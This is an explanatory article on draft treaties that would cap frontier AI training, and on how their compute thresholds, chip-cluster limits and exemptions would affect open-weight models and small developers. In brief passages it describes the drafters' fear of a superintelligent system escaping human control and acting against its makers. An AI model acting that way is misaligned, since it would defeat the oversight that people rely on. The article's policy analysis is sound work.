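# Exemptions and licences for open models in draft treaties on frontier AI

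## What the drafts would restrict and what open-source critics object to

Since 2023 a few research institutes and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would limit, or in some cases ban, the training of the most powerful AI systems. The drafters mainly worry that a company or government will build artificial superintelligence, their term for an AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control it. None of the drafts binds any state, but people who build, study and use open models still object to them, because limiting what developers may train also limits what they can give away.

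### Weights, training and FLOP

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The biggest models have trillions of them. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this until the training budget runs out.

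A company with a closed model keeps the file containing the model's weights on its own servers and sells answers. A company that releases open weights posts the file, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, although the training data and code may stay secret. Open-source AI is a stricter term, which requires the developer to also publish the code and enough about the data for other people to study the model and rebuild it. Many models described as open source only have open weights.

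Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples to suit the model to a purpose, such as medical notes or Welsh. Fine-tuning matters most to users of open weights, since few of them could afford pre-training but many can afford some fine-tuning. Writing better instructions for a model does not change its weights, so it is not training.

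The drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that several proposals use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion of them a second. At that speed, one chip would need some 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the threshold for the ban in two of the drafts. Companies reach it in weeks by running thousands of chips together. This measure appeals to treaty drafters because the chips are expensive, bulky and made by very few firms, so inspectors can count them, unlike files.

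### The six drafts

The oldest draft is a complete treaty text of fourteen articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). It proposes a Moratorium Threshold, a level of training computation above which states would prohibit AI systems, and a lower Danger Threshold, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety rules. States would also ban human-level AI, however much computation it took. A future international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

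Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a phased plan for policymakers, with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The advocacy group ControlAI published it in 2024. In the first phase, countries would pass their own laws and set up their own institutions, aiming to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. The second phase would set up international institutions. One outside critic, in *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, called the plan bold but doubted that it would work in China.

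*Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's essay for the Future of Life Institute, takes a more decentralised approach in its 2025 version. Chapter 8, "How to not build AGI", asks governments to cap both the total computation behind any AI output and the speed at which a model runs. The first cap is above the computation used to train any model at the time of writing. Below that cap, strict legal liability would apply to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and licensing requirements would become stricter as capability increases. Countries would enforce these rules themselves, under an agreement that must include the United States and China.

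*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), published in March 2025 by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, surveys earlier proposals and recommends a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would require developers above a compute threshold, set by government AI safety institutes, to submit to audits of their models, security and management. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that its development paused, but crossing the threshold would not by itself require a pause.

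*Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah, Raymond Koopmanschap and colleagues connected with the campaign group PauseAI, is mostly about how governments could stop dangerous training by controlling access to the computing it needs. PauseAI's separate 2024 proposal has its own threshold, which, according to Scholefield and colleagues, is also based on a model's size and whether its developers expect it to surpass GPT-4.

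The longest and most detailed text is the MIRI draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has argued for a halt to frontier development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it in November 2025, with a commentary on the articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a Strict Threshold, require approval for runs between that and a lower Monitored Threshold, and leave smaller runs alone. It would also gather AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that makes training cheaper or models more capable. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example for negotiators to work from and call its numbers guesses.

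The November MIRI draft had earlier versions. Scher (2025) presented one in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Another, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would mean human extinction. The website version has the same FLOP limits and the same ceiling on unmonitored chips as the MIRI draft. The main difference is who makes the decisions. In the website version, every member state has a vote in an International Superintelligence Agency, and a council of 15 supervises its staff. In the MIRI draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work under them.

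Under the website version, a developer's request for permission is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the wait as often as it likes. Under the MIRI draft, training cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from a list that the CTB keeps.

The same power of ten can stand for different amounts of computing in these texts because they count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. Aguirre counts all the computation that goes into an output, including what the model does while answering. Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists still disagree about what to count.

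### How a training rule reaches open models

Most of this has little to do with publishing a model. None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft deals with the release of weights, as described in MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to each article from May 2026. A developer who trained a small model within the limits could apparently publish it immediately.

A cap on training would limit open release, since any new open model would have to be trained within the cap. Anyone with a chip cluster above the permitted size would have to place it in a facility that the coalition monitors, though the owner could still use it remotely. The research limits cover distributed or decentralised training, which splits one training run across many separate machines. Volunteers without a data centre would need this technique to train a large model together.

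All three restrictions also apply to closed developers. OpenAI and Google would be barred from training above the Strict Threshold, just as a university would. At least on paper, then, open developers who object to the MIRI draft are objecting to something other than discrimination, which changes the substance of several standard objections.

Two of the texts would restrict release directly. Miotti's Article II requires states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the Moratorium Threshold. Posting weights is a transfer and keeping a copy is possession, so the rule, read literally, applies to both the company that posts the weights and anyone who downloads them. Aguirre would require licences for deployment as well as development, and would not allow a system's release until its developer had demonstrated its safety. He adds in a footnote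 that open-weight models should not be exempt from the safety criteria, because regulators should assume that users will remove a model's guardrails if they can.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no rule on release, but it would require security audits above its threshold. These audits normally check whether outsiders could get hold of the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a developer's plan to publish them. Scholefield and colleagues do not settle how audits should handle this case.

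### The six objections

Critics developed their case in 2023, before most of the drafts, mainly in arguments about national licensing. It also applies to treaties, with some adjustment.

Scientists most often object that restrictions would limit research access. A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it, remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and repeat the same experiment five years later. Through a company's website, the researcher sees only outputs, and only while the company keeps that version running. The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which Mozilla organised in October 2023, argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that openness lets independent researchers contribute.

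Critics can draw on Scher and colleagues' own case for a halt, a large part of which is that nobody can say why a model made a particular choice. If opacity is the problem, it seems odd to have fewer people studying the models. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that stronger models are too dangerous to create just to study them. A cap that applied to everyone would also change the complaint about academic access. Companies would have no new large models to keep from academics, but academics would still be shut out of the closed models that already exist.

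Open models also give users independence from vendors. A hospital or small firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone, and no supplier can raise the price, change the model's behaviour overnight or withdraw it. Some measures in the drafts are the kind these users fear. Miotti wants states to rehearse emergency plans, and his example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to withdraw access to it over the internet. Aguirre describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of computation before needing fresh permission, so that a "governor" could turn a model off by withholding that permission. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, although he notes that several parties could share the role. Aguirre considers this a safety feature, but people who chose open weights to avoid depending on a vendor would see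 it as giving a vendor the power to turn off their model.

The third complaint is that licensing would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing of models, with the surveillance needed to enforce it, would put an enormously useful technology in the hands of the few organisations permitted to build it, which would itself be dangerous.

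The drafters also worry about concentrated power, but they draw the opposite conclusion from Howard. Scher and colleagues expect that on the current course a private company will build superintelligence, and that if it stays under human control at all, perhaps one to ten people will control it. A ban would prevent that, but how convincing this argument is depends a good deal on whether the ban exempts anyone. Several earlier proposals do include an exemption. Miotti and Wasil, in another 2023 paper, wanted a single multinational consortium to develop the models that everyone else would be forbidden to build, and Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as funnelling all frontier development through one international body. Howard's argument applies directly to those proposals. It applies less to Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, which expressly refuses any exemption for an international laboratory.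 The MIRI draft has no such laboratory while the halt lasts, but the CTB may authorise exceptions above the Strict Threshold, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes, and a sceptic will want to know who is likely to get them.

Another objection is the cost to small developers. Reports, audits and legal advice cost roughly the same for a company with ten staff as for one with ten thousand. High thresholds in national law have kept this problem small because only the richest developers reach them, but treaty drafters mostly set lower ones, which cover smaller organisations. Scholefield and colleagues report that the first tier in the treaty proposals they surveyed ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^25 for the extra duties in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 for the Biden administration's executive order. MIRI remarks that its ceiling for unmonitored chips is about what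 a well-funded university laboratory owns.

Aguirre also wants "joint and several" liability for the riskiest systems, under which everyone responsible for a product can be made to pay and they settle their shares among themselves afterwards. It would apply to those who create, provide or host a model, but not to its end users. A developer who publishes weights does not know who will fine-tune them or for what, so the risk is hard to price, and presumably just as hard for a site that hosts other people's models. Aguirre would exempt systems that are small, weak, narrow or passive if the developer can show this through a legal process.

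The fifth objection is that compute is a poor proxy for danger, and hardly anyone disputes the facts behind it. Scholefield and colleagues cite Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who pointed out in 2024 that the link between computation and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk". Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Other measures have problems too, since there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and parameter counts mostly track compute while being harder to monitor.

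Both sides agree that computation is a poor measure of a model's danger, but they disagree about whether it overstates or understates that danger. Open-source developers object that some models above a cap are harmless, and conclude that regulators should target harmful uses instead. The drafters expect dangerous models to fit beneath the cap eventually because, by the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. They conclude that the cap must be low and that it must be possible to lower it further.

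The remaining objection is that the added risk from open models is unproven. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked what an open model lets a malicious person do that they could not already do with a search engine or a closed model. They called this difference marginal risk, and found that most existing studies did not measure it well enough to say. Scholefield and colleagues cite a related point from Luca Righetti about tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because being able to answer biology questions does not mean it can help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests settling the question with experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

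Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, while Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to prove safety. Much of the dispute over open models comes down to this choice, and more data would not resolve it unless the data were very one-sided. The marginal-risk objection also fits some drafts better than others. It was made for misuse, where one can compare a criminal who has the model with one who does not. It has little force against the main fear of Scher and colleagues, a system that acts against its makers, because that danger begins with training, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. It has more force against Miotti's ban on possession, which would cover models that people have had on their hard drives for years without visible catastrophe.

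### Where the models and the politics stand

The MIRI draft's cap would affect open developers from the first day. The models that Scher and colleagues list as slightly above the Strict Threshold include two with open weights, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by the middle of 2025. They also guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That gap is between countries and only loosely one between open and closed models, although the two overlap in DeepSeek's case.

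Political support for the drafts is much further off than the technology they need. Researchers and campaigners wrote all six. Existing law uses thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting and risk assessment, and even that has met setbacks in the United States, where California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and the Biden order is no longer in force. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. In its May 2026 guide, MIRI still treats the lack of political will as the usual objection and does not expect governments to adopt the text all at once. It envisions the United States and China first jointly promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country begins tracking its own chips. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of big training runs would come next,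 followed by negotiated limits on training, the part that open developers object to.

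## Exempting small training runs and small clusters

The MIRI draft would let people train small models without seeking approval. Article IV sorts training runs into three bands by size, and Article V separately exempts small groups of chips. These two articles contain most of the draft's concessions to hobbyists, students and small laboratories, and how useful those concessions are depends almost entirely on where the size limits are set.

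### The three bands in Article IV

Paragraph 3 of Article IV in Scher and colleagues' draft covers training runs below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. People who carry out these runs would not have to report them or admit inspectors, and they could use techniques that are not on the CTB's list. The draft's separate limits on research would still apply to them.

Useful models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fit under that line. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He also writes that no developer had yet used 10^27 FLOP on a model, so AlphaFold must have taken less than 10^22, and probably much less. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have looked harmless so far, and they wanted a line that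 hobbyists would not cross by accident.

Paragraph 2 covers training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run starts, the developer's government has to report it to the CTB, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors have to approve the run, and the CTB can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Paragraph 1 bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training has its own lower limit, meant for modifications of existing models.

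MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion note to the draft, puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. Cost rises roughly in line with FLOP, so a run at the Monitored Threshold would cost about $10,000. Runs that cost less than that are exempt from CTB oversight, and runs that cost more than a million dollars are prohibited. Between those limits, a company that spends $30,000 on a run would have to submit the same kind of report as one that spends $900,000, and preparing it could easily cost the smaller company more than the computing.

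Open developers may find it harder to accept how low the ban starts than to accept the paperwork. In the companion note, MIRI places the Strict Threshold far below the frontier models of the day, and adds that even those models are not yet dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty. MIRI argues for a low line because nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Companies forecast with scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to how well the model predicts text. Setting a safety limit this way would require knowing how prediction scores relate to real-world abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, when both are improving quickly.

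MIRI's paper also calls its thresholds a gamble. MIRI is betting that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even with better methods developed illegally afterwards. The exemption depends on the second bet, because inspectors would check techniques only above the Monitored Threshold. Below it, someone could use a forbidden new algorithm without anyone noticing, and MIRI has to hope that such a small run would not get them very far.

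The definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings to see which work best. This makes the exempt range a little smaller than it looks. Forty trial runs of 3 × 10^20 FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors counted the search as one run, a laboratory would need approval for it even though each trial used less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

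Training in stages creates the opposite problem. Neither the definitions nor Article IV explains how to add up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could apparently train to just under 10^22 FLOP, stop, and formally begin a new run from the same point. The obvious way to close this gap is to count all the training a model has ever had, but that would be awkward for open weights because different people may train the same model in turn. Someone who fine-tunes a model that four strangers have already fine-tuned would need to know how much computation each of them used. MIRI concedes that the counting rules still need work.

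### Sixteen chips

Article V requires clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be housed in monitored facilities, which states declare to the CTB. Smaller clusters could stay in an office, a university department or a garage. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues point out that very few individuals own that many.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly by calculating how much computation they could perform. In FP8, an 8-bit format that trades precision for speed, an H100 runs twice as fast as in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them could reach about 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, which leaves about 1.6 × 10^16. The cluster would then reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They call these assumptions realistic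 but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, both times would double.

The ban and the hardware limit fit together fairly well, because an exempt cluster would need two years to reach the ban's threshold. Nobody is likely to spend that long on a single run, and MIRI thinks such a run might be detected. But the owner of an exempt cluster can cross the Monitored Threshold in just over a week, as Scher and colleagues accept. In practice, the reporting rule would depend on honesty or whistleblowers for anyone training on 16 chips or fewer.

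For a laboratory that intends to comply, the hardware exemption is less useful than it seems. The chips need no monitoring, but the training runs that justify buying them need approval. Three months of continuous training on 16 H100s (two servers) uses about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twelve times the Monitored Threshold. American and Chinese inspectors have to approve such runs on site, and it seems impractical for them to visit every university department that owns two servers.

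A higher limit would have been easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits in the companion note that monitoring of clusters of 16 would probably be unreliable. The limit may therefore be too low to enforce reliably, in which case law-abiding owners would bear most of the burden.

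The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. One of its examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Read literally, the definition would cover three such servers in a university building even if each belonged to a different research group and they had never shared a job. It would also cover volunteers in different towns who pool 20 H100s over the internet for a joint run, even if none of them owns more than one. Their home connections would be far slower than 25 gigabits a second, but they would be working on one task.

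The text is also unclear about a cluster of exactly 16 chips, the size of two eight-chip servers, because Article II covers clusters above 16 and Article V exempts those below 16. This is presumably a drafting error.

A more serious uncertainty is whether owners of small clusters could replace their chips. Article VI would have the CTB track every newly made AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. This appears to mean that no new chip could go to an unmonitored owner, so the exemption would cover only hardware that people already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last a few years. In their commentary, however, they ask states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that new clusters do not go unnoticed, and they decline to require a register of every loose chip. That would make little sense if private sales had ended.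 The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, so small buyers would have to wait for it to learn whether a new graphics card counts.

### Where open research models fall

Anyone can estimate which band a language model belongs to by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

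*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The family suits this estimate because Ai2 has published the weights, the full training data, the code, the logs and thousands of copies of the models saved during training. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of data a developer could use to train a model of each size before reaching each of the MIRI draft's thresholds.

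| Parameters | Tokens that reach 10^22 FLOP | Tokens that reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 240 billion | 24 trillion |
| 13 billion | 130 billion | 13 trillion |
| 32 billion | 52 billion | 5.2 trillion |

Developers now commonly train open models of these sizes on several trillion tokens, so all three sizes would be far above the free band and need approval. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would be well below the ban, but the 32-billion-parameter model would be close to it. Inspectors could approve training it on three trillion tokens, which would take 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but not on six trillion, which would take 1.15 × 10^24. Olmo 3, Ai2's next generation, also has a 32-billion-parameter model, so it would have the same limit of 5.2 trillion tokens. These figures leave out failed runs, experiments and any training after the main run.

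Ai2 is one of the more compute-efficient developers. Walsh and colleagues report that its base models often match or beat Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three families with open weights but secret training data, while using less computation. If an efficient developer is already at the threshold with a mid-sized model, others have little room to build a larger one openly.

In one respect, the middle band would be easier for a fully open developer than for a company. The report to the CTB must include all the code and data, which Ai2 publishes anyway. A company that releases weights but keeps its data secret would have to show that data to foreign inspectors, although the draft restricts copying and disclosure. For Ai2, the main drawbacks would be delay and the possibility of a refusal.

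The leading open models are well beyond the line. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek later developed into R1, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b at 5 × 10^24. On an exempt cluster, by the draft's own arithmetic, the first would take six years and the second ten. Neither is a giant by the standards of closed models. (The formula works for these two only if one counts the parameters that each token actually passes through, since in both models that is a fraction of the total.)

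Under the draft, nobody could repeat either run, but developers might still be able to produce a model as good. MIRI expects the agreement to take effect a year or two after the companion note, and until then the computation needed for a given ability would keep falling threefold each year. After one year, a 10^24 run would match what a 3 × 10^24 run had achieved, and after two years it would match a 9 × 10^24 run. Open developers might then train something like DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120b within the cap, with approval and using techniques on the approved list. MIRI thinks recent progress has been faster than this, so the estimate may be cautious.

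How far open developers could get depends on research continuing until the agreement starts, because the draft aims to stop it afterwards. They could then get about as far as existing methods and 10^24 FLOP would take them. Companies could keep running the closed models they had already trained, some with far more computation. With neither side able to advance further, the companies would keep their lead.

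### The lines in the other drafts

The other drafts leave very different amounts of training alone, and some of them give no number at all.

| Draft | Free of duties | Reporting, regulation or audits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Below 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| 2023 treaty (Miotti) | Below 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No reporting below 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second | Reporting above either figure | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP a second |
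| *A Narrow Path* | No number in its executive summary | No number in its executive summary | No number in its executive summary |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Below a threshold that safety institutes would set | Above that threshold | No fixed line; a pause if an institute finds unacceptable risk |
| *Building the Pause Button* | No number in its conclusion | No number in its conclusion | Above "agreed safety thresholds" |

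Miotti's draft has the same ban as the MIRI draft but starts regulating at a threshold ten times lower. Counting operations as MIRI does, 16 H100s would cross his Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP in under 18 hours, and a 7-billion-parameter model would cross it after training on 24 billion tokens, a hundredth of what developers now typically use. His rule also covers more people, because states would have to make sure that anyone who develops *or uses* a system above the threshold can show that they follow proper safeguards, such as outside audits and probabilistic risk assessments. A hobbyist who downloads a mid-sized open model and chats with it has no duties under the MIRI draft, but on a strict reading of Miotti's Article II would have to be able to show the authorities that they follow such safeguards. Miotti probably had companies in mind, but he includes no exemption for private users.

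Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and he doesn't say how to convert between them. If regulators counted an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one, a developer working entirely in 8-bit could perform 4 × 10^24 of them before reaching the ban's Moratorium Threshold. DeepSeek-V3's figure might then fall under the threshold, though it would not if regulators counted every operation equally. His treaty also has no hardware exemption like the MIRI draft's 16 chips, since states would have to report only "large concentrations" of advanced chips, and it gives no number for "large". Article XI lets any state regulate models below both thresholds however it chooses, so a small developer could be exempt from the treaty and still face a strict national law.

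Aguirre is the most permissive on size. His cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than the other two, and even his reporting requirement starts above DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Even counting the computation used for answering, neither model could reach the cap without an enormous amount of work on a single answer. He also sets a separate limit on speed, with reporting required from 10^18 FLOP a second. By his rough conversion, that is about what 1,000 H100s deliver when running a model, or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which cost some $5 million. The cap is a hundred times higher, at 10^20. A firm that serves an open model from a few dozen chips would be far below both thresholds.

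Small size is one of Aguirre's grounds for exempting a system from strict liability, but a small system could still need a licence because licensing depends on capability. He suggests that an expert virology system should go in a higher licensing tier even if it is narrow and passive. MIRI would exempt small training runs whatever they produce, while Aguirre would exempt most runs from the cap and then license the resulting models by capability. An open developer with a large but ordinary model would do better under Aguirre's proposal, and one with a tiny model that is very good at biology would do better under MIRI's, at least if the CTB keeps its current thresholds.

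Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a compute threshold for their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Safety institutes would set it, and could also revise it, decide how to calculate it and add other measures, so a small developer reading the proposal cannot tell whether it applies to them. The earlier proposals that the paper surveys differ widely. Tolga Bilge, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, had drafted a treaty of his own that would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested starting regulation at 10^24, and PauseAI suggested 10^25. A fully open 32-billion-parameter model trained on five trillion tokens would be far above Bilge's lower threshold, just below Trager's and well below PauseAI's.

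The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* describes its goal in years and conditions, not in computation. One condition is that AIs should not improve other AIs. A critic wrote that this would be either too unpopular for anyone to carry out or too weak to matter. Its writers answered that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AIs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written as code by people, and so leaves most harmless software untouched. A reply to them suggested that nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, would then be a found system. That seems right about the definition. Training is a form of mathematical optimisation whether it takes 10^19 FLOP or 10^26, so a student's first neural network is as much a found system as GPT-4. The definition therefore excludes conventional software but does not, by itself, exempt small training runs.

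### Who the exemptions reach

The MIRI draft would exempt most hobbyists, who only fine-tune models that others have released. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula allows 24 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the text of more than 200,000 novels, before the training reaches 10^22 FLOP. Students who build small models to learn how they work would also be exempt, as would many scientists with narrow models like AlphaFold. If these people can still buy chips, the cost objection largely disappears for them, because they would have no paperwork to file or fees to pay.

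Small laboratories get less, although they can keep a modest cluster and train small models on it freely, which is more lenient than Miotti's 10^21 line. A group that wants to train its own language model with a few billion parameters, on as much data as its competitors use, will need approval every time. MIRI's figures imply that such a run costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is within reach of a university grant or a young company. The burden of getting approval would fall on these groups, and a rich developer could bear it more easily.

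Groups that release the strongest open models get nothing from the exemptions, and it is hard to see how they could. If the exemptions covered training runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's, they would also cover closed companies training at that scale, and the treaty would no longer hold anyone below the 2025 frontier. MIRI's draft leaves leading open developers outside the exemptions rather than raising the threshold for everyone and accepting a smaller safety margin. Those developers could reasonably reply that Aguirre's cap is also meant to prevent superintelligence but would allow their present models. MIRI and Aguirre disagree about how much margin the world needs. Aguirre relies on liability and licensing to deal with dangerous systems below a high cap, while MIRI doubts that anyone could recognise a dangerous system before its training had finished.

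## How the exemptions could shrink over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, such as cleaning the data better, redesigning the network, or better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Because of this algorithmic progress, a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable models over time. The MIRI draft therefore lets officials lower its thresholds, and how long the exemptions last depends largely on how fast the computation needed for training falls.

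### How fast training gets cheaper

The draft's figure of a threefold fall every year comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, from two to six.

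*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a higher estimate. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score, C. It then uses the formula C = k log F + b, where F is the training computation, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

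The weak point is k, because Ho and his co-authors had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Two of the families imply a yearly factor of four or five, and the third implies 20. They distrust the third result but found no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The central estimate rose to nine when they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

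Scher published a much higher figure the same month, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at how quickly the smallest training run able to reach a given score shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60. His best guess was 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Because his method picks out the most efficient model at each score, one wrong estimate of a model's training computation can distort the trend. Such an error made an early version give 200. One critic in the paper's comments thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models with benchmarks in mind, but agreed that three was too low for what Scher was measuring.

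Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while Scher's figures also reflect better post-training and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation makes it easy to copy an existing capability but helps much less to reach a new one. Scher and colleagues mainly want the ban to stop new capabilities, so the slower rates are probably the better guide to how quickly its threshold would have to fall. The faster rates are more useful for estimating how soon a small laboratory could match the big closed models of 2025.

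Algorithmic progress may also not proceed at a steady yearly rate. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72 percent of the gains at 2023 scale (measured logarithmically) came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Long stretches of small refinements separated such leaps. The gains were also far smaller in tiny training runs, perhaps only twentyfold at 10^16 FLOP. Those runs are a million times smaller than the Monitored Threshold, so they cannot show what happens near it. But Ho and colleagues also suspect that progress could be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, though they lacked the data to check. If so, the limits that matter to hobbyists would not need to fall as quickly as the ban threshold.

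### From 10^24 to 10^22

The MIRI draft's ban starts at 100 times the computation at which oversight begins. If the CTB lowered the ban threshold to keep it at the same level of capability, it would reach the current oversight threshold after log 100 / log r years, where r is the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for that capability each year.

| Yearly factor | Estimate | Time for the ban to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
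|---|---|---|
| 3 | The MIRI draft | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 2.6 years |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 2.1 years |
| 20 | MIRI, best guess for catch-up | 1.5 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | 1.1 years |

At that point the ban would start at the current limit for training without approval, so every run that now needs approval would be illegal. If the CTB kept a hundredfold gap between its two thresholds, only runs below 10^20 FLOP could go ahead without approval. Someone fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model could then use about 240 million tokens, the text of some 2,000 novels, which is still enough for most purposes. The limit would restrict training from scratch much more, since even a model with one billion parameters would reach it after 17 billion tokens.

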